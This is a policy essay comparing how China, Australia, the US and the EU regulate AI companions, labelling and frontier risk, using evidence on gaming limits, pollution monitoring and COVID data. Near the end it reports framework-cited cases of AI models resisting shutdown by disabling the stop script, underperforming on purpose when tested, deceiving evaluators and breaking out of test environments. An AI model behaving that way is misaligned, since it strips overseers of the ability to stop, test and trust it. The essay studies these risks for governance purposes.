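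The smaller apps, whose whole business is romance, complied less. Journalists from *Beijing News* tested eight of them for *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), a month after the rules took effect. In six, a user could dismiss the pop-up about minor mode with one tap and continue in adult mode. The other two required a name and an identity number but did not check the user's face. A girl in the last year of lower secondary school told the paper she had four accounts and had registered with the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister. She spent two to three hours a day with her characters in term time and at least five in the holidays. In one app's minor mode, a character in a story about a young inventor still went along with being the reporter's girlfriend.

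Other reports are more favourable. Zhong (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, found that apps including EVE and MoMood now required identity checks for adults, and that some platforms locked minors out between 10 pm and 6 am. Both accounts can be true, because a handful of apps chosen by a journalist is not a random sample. Together they suggest that apps did comply in August, but unevenly. According to *Southern Metropolis Daily*, Miaowu Phone added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

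The CAC seems to know about the weak points. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (Peng, 2026) describes a four-month campaign on protecting minors online, announced on 20 July. Its second phase includes checking how users enter and leave minor mode. Of the 133 generative AI services that completed filing in September and October, the CAC's notice identifies one as a companion service. The number may be this low because many companion apps run on models that were already on the list.

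Some of the improvement came before the rules. EchoMe disappeared from app stores in late May after a newspaper investigation led the local internet regulator to intervene, and MoMood suspended its service the same month. A comparison starting on 15 July would miss these changes, while one starting in April would mix the effect of the rules with that of the newspaper investigation.

### What happened to users

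The shutdowns hurt some of the people they were supposed to protect. A 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with a virtual boyfriend cried for days, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Some users tried to rebuild their characters in other apps from saved conversations.

One case in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) shows how hard it is to classify such losses. A woman had built a Doubao character modelled on her former boyfriend and exchanged 35,000 messages with it. By her own account, this became an addiction that kept her from moving on, which is the harm described in the rules. Doubao went further than the rules required and closed the feature, but she moved her data to another ByteDance app, Maoxiang, and paid for a new version of him on a third platform.

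Sixth Tone also reports that many users moved from Doubao and Qwen to several other apps. If most dependent users moved, total dependence may have changed little, and they may now be using apps with weaker safeguards. If the people who quit were mostly casual users, usage figures would fall while the serious cases remained. Angela Zhang told ABC News that she doubted the rules would damage the industry much, since companies were already working on alternatives. If she is right, a large drop in dependence is less likely.

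A rule that reduces use of companion chatbots could also take away something useful along with the harm. Just Security cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7 per cent of those found it helpful, though such self-reports are weak evidence that the advice helped.

The American evidence is no better. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in November 2025, while families were suing it and before California's law took effect, so liability can evidently produce the same abrupt caution as a Chinese regulation. The national consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, opened an inquiry into seven companies in September 2025. Just Security found that almost a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. From July 2027, California will require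 companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. This is another measure of output, not harm, because more referrals could mean more distress or better detection.

### How to measure the effect on dependence

China has a baseline for measuring whether its rules on AI companions reduce dependence. In a 2025 survey of over 8,500 respondents by the China Youth and Children Research Center, more than a fifth of the minors said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Repeating the survey would be cheap, but a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because AI use is growing anyway. Dependence could still rise under a rule that works, but more slowly than it would have without the rule.

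The ban on virtual partners gives researchers a better comparison, because it stops at the eighteenth birthday. People aged 17 and 18 are much alike in most respects, so changes that affect both groups should cancel out:

effect = (change among 17-year-olds) − (change among 18-year-olds)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dependence falls from 20 to 17 per cent among 17-year-olds and from 19 to 18 per cent among 18-year-olds. The estimated effect is (−3) − (−1), or a fall of 2 percentage points. If the ban cut off only 40 per cent of the 17-year-olds, and the others did not change, the effect on those it reached was 2 ÷ 0.4, or a fall of 5 percentage points. A good rule that many people evade can therefore have a weak average effect, and regulators would need to know whether the rule was ineffective or widely evaded.

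This design would miss the closures at Doubao and Qwen, which affected adults too. To measure the effects of those closures, researchers could follow people who lost a character and compare them with similar people whose apps stayed open, including data on both groups from before July. They should ask about all the apps a person uses, because researchers who looked only at Doubao would count the woman with three versions of her former boyfriend as a success.

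Researchers can also compare New York and California with states that had no such law, provided the companies did not change their products nationwide. The number of suicides in any one state is probably too small to reveal a modest effect within a year or two.

### The limits on gaming

China had already used identity checks to restrict minors' access to online games, and there is a large study of the results. From November 2019, the rules limited minors to 90 minutes of play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

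In a 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, David Zendle and colleagues tested whether heavy play became less common after the limits began. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. They analysed automatic records of more than seven billion hours of play in tens of thousands of games, from over two billion accounts in China.

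Heavy play did not fall after the limits took effect. It was 1.14 times as likely on an account in a given week as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). The team did not treat this as a meaningful increase, because they had decided in advance that only a factor of 2 would matter in practice. A check on the stricter limits of 2021 gave a similar result.

This is good evidence that the limits did not transform gaming in China, but much weaker evidence about children, because the records did not include players' ages. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of the time spent on its games in China in September 2020. If their share of heavy play in the study was similar, a rule that ended all heavy play by minors would have lowered total heavy play by only about 6 per cent. A rise of just over a fifth among everyone else would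 have hidden that drop, and the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the rule. Minors' true share may be larger, since many play on adults' accounts, but it can't be measured from these data.

In September 2021 the government cut minors' gaming allowance to one hour, between 8 and 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. By Tencent's figures, minors' share of playing time fell to 0.7 per cent that month and 0.4 per cent a year later. In November 2022 the industry's association reported that more than three-quarters of young gamers played for less than three hours a week, and declared the addiction problem basically solved.

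Those figures come from an industry that wanted less pressure from the government, and they depend on the company knowing which players are children. Tencent counts a boy who plays on his grandmother's account as an adult. The company's numbers and Zendle's can both be right if many children stopped playing on their own accounts and the heaviest players found another way to play.

A convincing study would again compare people just below and just above 18, using their true ages and records from their devices instead of their game accounts. It would also measure sleep, schoolwork and time on video apps, because a child who swaps three hours of games for three hours of short videos has obeyed the rule but may not have benefited.

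### Labels on AI-generated content

The steps between rule and outcome are easier to see with labels. The recommendation algorithm rules issued at the end of 2021 required platforms to label synthetic material before distributing it, but this first version specified no format and had little effect. The current measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a national standard that sets out the technical details. Singer and Sheehan report that China's AI policy community celebrated the simultaneous start as a breakthrough.

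Under the new system, the company whose tool makes an image or video adds the visible and hidden labels. A platform then checks each upload for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

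Losses compound across stages. Suppose 90 per cent of AI videos receive a hidden label, 80 per cent of those keep it through editing and copying, and platforms read it correctly 90 per cent of the time. Then only about 65 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) reach viewers with a confirmed label. People who want to deceive will also choose tools that add no label or remove it, so the remaining 35 per cent is likely to contain a large share of the harmful material.

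Evidence on compliance in China is limited. *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested companion apps in April and May 2026, about eight months after the rules took effect, and found problems including unclear AI labels. The test covered only a few apps, which were also breaking other rules, so it provides little evidence about the big video platforms.

There has been at least one proper audit of AI labelling outside China. In 2025 Indicator, which Mantzarlis co-founded, posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only about 30 per cent correctly. Their labelling was mostly voluntary, so the result is a useful benchmark for China's binding rule. Researchers could repeat the exercise on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in a few days. If Chinese platforms labelled 80 per cent correctly, that would be strong evidence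 that the rule had changed company behaviour.

Labelling two-thirds of synthetic content would not by itself show that fewer people were deceived. Someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone never sees a label. Incomplete labelling can also backfire. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe false headlines without warnings. If viewers learn to expect a label on everything synthetic, the unlabelled third may become more convincing.

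Platforms could measure the effect of labels on synthetic media by showing the labels to a random half of viewers and comparing how many in each half believe or share the content. For fraud, the relevant outcome is money lost to scams that used synthetic media. China introduced labelling rules before the EU, which allows a limited comparison, but fraud differs so much between countries that changes in reported losses would be hard to attribute to labels.

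### Australia's ban on social media for under-16s

Democracies also adopt sweeping rules before knowing whether the rules work. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty. Like China's companion rules, the ban relies on companies to work out who is a child, but Australia has no equivalent of China's national system of identity checks.

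Here too, the first big number measured output. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so that is almost two accounts per child. Many children had accounts on several platforms, and some accounts were probably dormant. The total doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, or how many opened new accounts with a false date of birth.

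Australia was better at planning its evaluation in advance. The law requires an independent review within two years of the ban's start. The online safety regulator, eSafety, also commissioned a study with Stanford University's Social Media Lab that follows several thousand young people and their parents over time. Following the same people lets researchers distinguish children who gave up social media from those who moved to platforms outside the ban, and look for unwanted effects such as isolation.

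Tracking the same teenagers over time is not enough on its own to measure the ban's effect, because teenagers change a great deal in two years whatever the law does. Researchers can also compare those just under 16 with those just over it. If the ban improves sleep, the younger group should sleep better than the older one, and by a wider margin than before December 2025. This comparison probably understates the effect, because the ban also affects the older group, who have less reason to use Instagram once their younger friends have all left.

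New Zealand provides another comparison while it has no such ban. If sleep or distress among 14-year-olds followed similar trends in the two countries before the ban and diverged afterwards, but 19-year-olds showed no similar divergence, the ban would be the most likely cause. Researchers would need answers to the same survey questions in both countries, preferably including several years of answers from before the ban.

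## Whether an authoritarian government can find out what is going wrong

A regulator can correct a bad rule only after learning that it is bad. Someone lower down usually knows first, such as a factory inspector, a nurse or the parent of a teenager who won't stop using a chatbot. Authoritarian states often have an information problem, meaning that rulers struggle to learn bad news because officials, firms and citizens expect punishment for reporting it. A government that learns of its mistakes late will also correct them late, which weakens the case for acting fast.

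A simple model shows how the problem arises. A local official who discovers a failure can report it or hide it. Reporting it costs the official f, perhaps a lost promotion. Hiding it costs F, but only if superiors find out, which happens with probability q. An official who thinks only of their career hides the failure whenever

q × F < f

Suppose, with invented numbers, that f is 10 and F is 40. The official then hides any failure with less than a 25 per cent chance of coming out. If leaders double f to 20 to get tougher on bad results, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. Demanding better results can therefore leave leaders knowing less. They can offset this by raising q, the chance that a hidden failure comes out, through inspections, sensors, courts, a free press or citizens who complain. But courts, journalists and citizens can also expose the leaders, so authoritarian governments restrict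 them.

China restricts complaints without banning them. Political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors left a lot of harsh criticism of officials online but deleted posts that could lead to collective action, even some that supported the government. This is one form of selective responsiveness, in which a government answers some public complaints and silences others.

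### Evidence that such states can learn

Chinese officials answer some complaints, and they answer more under threat. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu posted requests for help with Dibao, a cash benefit for people on very low incomes, on the official web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third of the counties replied. In a random selection of posts, they also hinted at collective action or threatened to tell higher levels of government. Either threat raised the reply rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member did not raise it.

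County leaders also typically get regular summaries of the complaints posted on the forums. But Dibao is a national policy, so the posts were requests for something Beijing already wanted officials to provide, and officials had little to lose by answering. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, officials may respond differently to other subjects, such as reports of corruption.

A later experiment measured changes in pollution itself. China's environment ministry has sensors at 24,620 large industrial plants, which produce more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. The hourly readings are public. Regulators could see every recorded violation, yet more than a third of the plants broke the emissions limits in 2019.

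*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports an eight-month experiment in which volunteers complained whenever a plant in one of the treatment groups exceeded its pollution limit. They complained about some plants privately to the regulator or the company, and about others publicly on Weibo, a social network similar to X. Compared with plants that got no complaints, public complaints reduced later violations by more than 60 per cent, and private ones with nearly the same wording reduced them by about 25 per cent. Plants that got public complaints also had 12.2 per cent lower concentrations of sulphur dioxide in their emissions.

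Even slight publicity made officials work harder. When the team added ten likes and shares to a Weibo post, the regulator became 40 per cent more likely to reply and nearly 65 per cent more likely to inspect the plant. Officials did not seem to neglect other plants as a result, since pollution did not rise at plants without complaints.

Regulators learned nothing new about the pollution from the complaints, only that someone minded and that others could see it. So a government may have perfect data and still not act on it. The experiment also shows that public pressure can work under one-party rule, at least when people complain about companies that break rules the central government wants enforced.

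The central government has also caught local officials misreporting. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when Chinese cities switched to automatic air monitors. There is no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day of the switch, so a lasting jump in the readings suggests that the earlier ones were false. Across 654 before-and-after comparisons, reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the old ones had been about a quarter too low (1 − 1/1.35).

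The increase appeared in more than 70 per cent of the cities, according to the American Economic Association, so misreporting was widespread. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often, so the false readings had misled residents as well as the central government.

### Evidence that the news gets distorted

Local officials soon found ways to distort the machines' readings. Some had water sprayed near the sensors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government therefore removed nearly 1,500 monitoring stations from local control and hired six private firms to run them.

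*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that city governments then began giving these firms other business. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm monitoring its air rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, the stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. City officials also took fewer actions against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, this collusion cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the improvement the reform had brought in cities with such contracts.

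Fisman and Wang found a cruder distortion in 2017. From 2004, China gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded them risked losing promotions. Reported death totals were then much more often just below the ceilings than just above them. Accidents alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so some officials were probably adjusting the figures. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that passed the incentive down to city officials, and part of that fall may be real.

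Officials can also meet a target without falsifying anything. A river monitoring station detects only pollution from upstream, so they can improve its readings without controlling factories downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares factories just upstream of the stations with those just downstream. The upstream factories discharged over 57 per cent less organic pollution. They were also over 24 per cent less productive, mainly because they had spent heavily on cleaning up.

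The gap appeared only after 2003, when Beijing tied promotions to the readings, and most of it came from cities whose leaders had a chance of promotion. It was larger where the stations were automatic. Officials who could no longer fake the readings had to improve them, and they did so by cleaning the water that the stations measured. But the average official water grade improved by 0.6 on a six-point scale between 2002 and 2007. The policy probably cleaned some water but directed too much of the effort to a few kilometres of river.

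Economic statistics suggest that the problem extends beyond China. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* summarises Luis Martínez's comparison of official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

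Leaders don't necessarily believe false official figures. Local officials may falsify some figures to deceive the central government, which may falsify others to deceive everyone else. Leaders may also have private ways of checking. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told an American diplomat in 2007 that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the growth figures were unreliable. The reported plan to track AI's effect on jobs through electricity use and mobile payments takes the same approach.

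### Campaigns as a substitute for knowing

When leaders can't tell whether officials are enforcing a rule, they can order something crude enough for anyone to check. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, an industrial city in eastern China, over its pollution. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production, including some that inspectors had found compliant, and made 412 more reduce their output. A senior local official estimated that these measures eliminated 60,000 jobs and led to defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans.

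Van der Kamp, in *Clean Air at What Cost?*, uses the term "blunt force regulation" for closing factories instead of enforcing emission limits on them, and found it in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities between 2010 and 2015. Enforcing limits requires inspectors to measure emissions honestly at many different factories. Beijing can't easily verify that they do, but it can verify that a factory is closed. Such closures are therefore partly a response to weak control over officials, even though they look like a sign of strength.

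Nationally, the campaigns reduced pollution more than ordinary regulation did. In Linyi, fine particles fell by 25 per cent between January and May 2015, though winter heating raises pollution in January, which makes the fall look larger. But the improvements often faded months later, when production recovered and officials went back to protecting polluters. The campaigns also closed clean factories along with dirty ones, which gave owners little reason to invest in cutting pollution.

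Campaigns can destroy information as well. Van der Kamp told Goron (2023) about a local official who admitted that blanket closures help bureaucrats cover up past misdeeds. When an inspector catches one factory breaking the rules, someone asks which official had been ignoring it, but closing every factory in the city avoids that question. Van der Kamp also found blunt force regulation in India, the Philippines and Britain, so it does not require an authoritarian government. But authoritarian leaders can make it harsher and keep it going longer because they can override public opposition.

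The CAC's campaigns against AI products have a similar appeal, because removed products are much easier to count than dependent users.

### COVID-19 and the question of speed

Nearly every government faced the same problem within a few months in the COVID-19 pandemic, so the pandemic is the best available test of whether authoritarian states act faster and better. China's lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020 convinced many observers that they do.

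Cross-country studies disagree about whether authoritarian governments responded faster to the coronavirus pandemic. An early study, *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus* (Piazza and Stronko, 2020), found that they reached their strictest measures sooner, although these were no stricter than those of democracies. *Do institutions matter in a crisis?* (Schmotz and Tansey, 2023) examined eight kinds of restriction and three kinds of economic support in 186 countries and found no general difference in speed. *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2025) covered 188 countries and found that democracies imposed lockdowns faster.

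The three studies timed different measures, which may explain much of their disagreement. The results also depend on when the count starts, as they do for AI rules. Piazza and Stronko counted from the first reported cases, so a government that hid its first cases would appear to have responded faster than it did. The two later studies had more data and do not support the idea that authoritarian governments were faster.

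On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors online about patients with an illness resembling SARS. On 3 January the police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. The government confirmed on 20 January that people were infecting one another and closed off the city three days later, 24 days after Li's warning. VoxEU describes an early lack of transparency that let the virus spread, followed by a strong national response once Xi Jinping had approved it.

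Strict rules also did not guarantee obedience. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Democracies have responded more effectively to COVID-19 than autocracies, study shows*, autocracies imposed stricter limits on movement, but people's movement fell less than in democracies. The researchers suggest this was because citizens of democracies trusted their governments more. This finding does not fully support the title, since less travel is only a step towards fewer deaths.

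### Counting the dead

Official COVID-19 statistics made autocracies look far better at saving lives. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) compares official deaths up to September 2021 with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal period, and treats the difference as a measure of under-reporting. The table gives averages per 100,000 people for countries above and below the midpoint of a V-Dem democracy index. The last column is the sum of the other two.

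| | Officially reported | Estimated unreported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More autocratic countries | 39 | 152 | 191 |
| More democratic countries | 116 | 51 | 167 |

Democracies had about three times as many officially reported deaths per person as autocracies, but slightly fewer deaths once unreported ones were included. The statistical models showed no clear overall link between democracy and actual deaths, though among high-capacity states, democracies had fewer deaths than autocracies. Knutsen and Kolvani think good results need both an administration able to act on information and leaders with reasons to want that information.

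The estimates are uncertain because many countries publish no usable mortality data, and *The Economist*, which produced the estimates, used a statistical model to fill the gaps. A few of the model's 121 inputs were measures of democracy, which could influence the comparison between regime types. Some deaths also went unreported because of poor record-keeping rather than deceit, although the gap between regime types remained after Knutsen and Kolvani accounted for state capacity.

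### The end of zero-COVID

The data in that study end before China's hardest test, the Omicron variant. For almost three years China tried to eliminate every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, which kept deaths very low through 2020 and 2021. Omicron spread much faster and made the policy far more expensive in 2022. Shanghai was locked down for about two months that spring.

China's leaders suppressed doubts about their zero-COVID policy. In May 2022 the Communist Party's top body promised to fight any speech that distorted, doubted or rejected it. When the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable a few days later, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. In late November protests broke out in several cities after a deadly fire in Urumqi, where many people blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. On 7 December the government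 dropped most of its restrictions.

China was badly prepared for the wave of infections that followed the end of zero-COVID. In November 2022 only about two-thirds of people over 80 had completed a basic course of vaccination, and about 40 per cent had received a booster. The government knew these figures and published them, but nobody in the system could publicly demand a plan for leaving zero-COVID while there was still time to vaccinate more old people.

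The authorities later announced nearly 60,000 hospital deaths between 8 December and 12 January. Hong Xiao and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. They had to work from obituaries at three universities and from online searches, so the range of their estimate is wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million.

Zero-COVID may still have saved many lives. In China, 1.87 million deaths is about 130 per 100,000 people. The United States had by then recorded about 1.1 million COVID-19 deaths, or roughly 330 per 100,000, despite having good data, a free press and vaccines available to every adult since the spring of 2021. Americans could read the death toll every day but still did not agree on what to do.

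China's zero-Covid policy shows the risk of acting fast without open criticism. The policy worked in 2020 but had become a mistake by 2022, and the government took most of a year to correct it. It then ended the policy so abruptly that the change also caused great harm.

### Which AI harms a regulator can see

Sensors helped China's central government learn about pollution because they measure the harm directly, without relying on reports from officials who may fear for their jobs. Few AI harms can be measured this way. The table gives a rough judgement of what a central regulator can observe without anyone's cooperation.

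| Harm | What the regulator can observe directly | Who tends to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | Most of it, by questioning public chatbots | The regulator's own testers |
| Missing labels on AI-generated content | Much of it, by sampling posts | Viewers and platforms |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Only cases that victims report | Victims and banks |
| Dependence on chatbots | Little beyond hours of use | Families, teachers and doctors |
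| Dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model | Almost nothing | Company staff and invited testers |

Of the harms from AI, China's government regulates politically forbidden content most strictly, and it can also measure that harm best. The Party's fear of losing power probably explains most of the strictness, but ease of measurement may add to it. An official can show superiors that a chatbot refuses 97 per cent of forbidden questions, but no comparable number exists for loneliness.

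The pollution studies suggest that regulators need to be careful even with harms they can measure. Chinese AI companies run their own content tests, much as cities once ran their own air monitors, although the authorities also test each model before launch. Developers who know roughly what a test covers can train a model to pass it, like the officials who cleaned up only the water that reached the sensor. A regulator can make this harder by changing its questions often and testing models again after launch.

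Private testing firms might not solve the problem. Firms that sell compliance services to AI companies have the same reason to be lenient as the six firms that monitored the air. Outside testers in democracies can also be compromised if they depend on a developer for income or for access to its models.

AI should be easier for Beijing to supervise than pollution in one respect, because a few dozen companies make most of the important models and the CAC can deal with them directly. Air quality depended on hundreds of city governments, each with its own factories to protect. For AI, the bigger danger is that the central regulator will find out only about harms it already thought to test for.

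Complaints can fill part of that gap. But the Weibo experiment suggests that reports to the CAC's new complaints platform will achieve much less if the public can't see them.

### Who can report AI harms in China

Chinese law protects some people who report wrongdoing. The constitution gives citizens the right to criticise and complain about officials, and forbids retaliation. The food safety law forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report them. Since December 2021 the market regulator has offered up to 1 million yuan for reports of serious violations. But the generative AI measures do not protect employees who report an AI company.

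Journalists can investigate private companies, within limits, as they did with companion apps, but reporting on the state's own failures is far more dangerous. In December 2020 a Shanghai court sentenced Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who had filmed in Wuhan early in the pandemic, to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". A reporter would probably be safe revealing that a chatbot was flirting with children, but would risk punishment for revealing that a police AI system was identifying the wrong people. Harms from the government's own AI are therefore among the least likely to become public.

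Researchers in China can publish unflattering results about Chinese models, as the Tongji University team did when it found that some fell short of the content standard. Rules on software flaws are more restrictive. Since September 2021, companies have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available. That December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told Log4j's developers abroad without promptly telling the ministry.

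Keeping a flaw secret while its maker repairs it is normal elsewhere too, but the Chinese rules also ensure that the state learns of the flaw early. A state that applied this approach to AI models could know a lot about their dangers while the public knew little. Its regulators could act on what they knew, but nobody outside the government could tell whether they had.

### When democracies ignore the warnings

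Democracies have more ways for bad news to get out, but their governments can still ignore or suppress it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful example because a simple automated system caused the harm.

From 2015 the Australian government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The system divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The system would count 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, treat the person as having hidden earnings while on benefits, and demand money back.

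Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method had no proper legal basis. From 2017, members of a review tribunal ruled against such debts. The government did not appeal, and since the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, few people learned of the rulings. The government did not abandon the method until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

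The officials behaved as the inequality at the start of this section predicts. They had strong reasons not to admit failure and expected the problem to stay hidden. In the end, a person with a wrongly calculated debt could take the government to court, and a public inquiry later forced officials to explain themselves under oath. That took more than four years, so the democratic process was slow, but victims in China would have had much less chance of forcing the government to stop.

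### Gaps in whistleblower protection

Employees of AI companies are often the first who could know about a serious problem with a new model, and democracies protect them unevenly. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It protects those who report internally or to the authorities, but protects those who go to the press only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It also requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law, so it may not protect an engineer who is worried about a danger that no rule yet covers.

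California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law has been broken. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But it protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a contractor who tests the same model or a designer who happens to see the results. Someone worried that a chatbot is making teenagers dependent would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct.

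Companies can also discourage people from speaking out without breaking any of these laws. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days of press reports about it.

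## Whether state control extends to the most dangerous AI systems

China's control over chatbots' public output does not automatically extend to frontier risks, which are much harder for a regulator to observe. A model that can break into computer networks may be running inside a laboratory, or on the computer of someone abroad who downloaded it. Official Chinese documents have described such dangers plainly since 2024, but very little in them is binding.

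### What China has on paper

| Instrument | Date | What it adds on frontier risk | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety commitments | December 2024, expanded July 2025 | Pledges to test models and prevent frontier risks | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | A principle of "preventing loss of control" | No |
| TC260 emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Advice on handling AI incidents | No |
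| Cybersecurity Law amendment | January 2026 | A general promise of more risk monitoring | Yes, but without specific duties for developers |
| Policy document on AI agents | May 2026 | Developers should be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by agents | Not a regulation, though three agencies issued it |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Self-improving AI, attacks by agents, a scheme for managing agent risks | No |
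| Central Committee and State Council guidance | October 2026 | One sentence on monitoring, warning and emergency response | On officials, not directly on companies |

Official thinking has developed across the three versions of the framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 version did not rule out a future AI copying itself, acquiring outside resources and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also found growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models.

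The standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that development escape human control. The framework also lists ways a model may misbehave while pursuing a goal, such as taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving its evaluators or hiding what it can do.

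A box in the text describes real cases. Some models refused to shut down and disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others performed worse on purpose once they detected that they were being tested, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 attributes these cases to "industry reports" and names no company, country or date. The breakouts closely resemble incidents that American companies had disclosed that summer.

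The same document calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, and it is not law. Nevertheless, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Chinese state television that regulators can measure companies against it, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). This could matter a great deal because the content standard that chatbots must now meet in practice also began as a technical document from TC260, and the committee turned it into a national standard in less than two years.

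Something similar may be happening with agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 made agent safety one of its priorities for 2026. A 90-page report from a standards body, which *AI Safety in China* covered in the spring, identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight standards. A year later, the CAC still appears to be in no rush to write new binding rules and to be using TC260's annual updates to stay influential, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggested in 2025.

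The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the highest authorities in the country, issued the October guidance, a long document about economic growth. In the official text that Xinhua published on 9 October, the sentence on AI safety comes at the end of an item on spreading AI through every industry. In it, the two bodies call for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable". A later item on market regulation mentions stronger governance of AI and biology in half a line. Ministries cannot ignore a sentence from the Central Committee, but this one sets no deadline and names no responsible ministry.

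China Daily reports that 17 Chinese firms signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. In July 2025, companies renewed them under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutes that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes and has no regulatory powers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that made separate commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had yet fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

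Courts can put some pressure on developers after harm occurs. In 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability for AI. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that providers of AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. According to the official commentary, developers of more autonomous systems owe a higher duty of care. A developer that ignored the advice in Framework 3.0 might therefore find it harder to argue that it had been careful. But liability works poorly against catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

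### Binding duties in the United States and Europe

California, New York and the EU have passed laws specifically for the most capable models. The table compares them with the closest Chinese rules.

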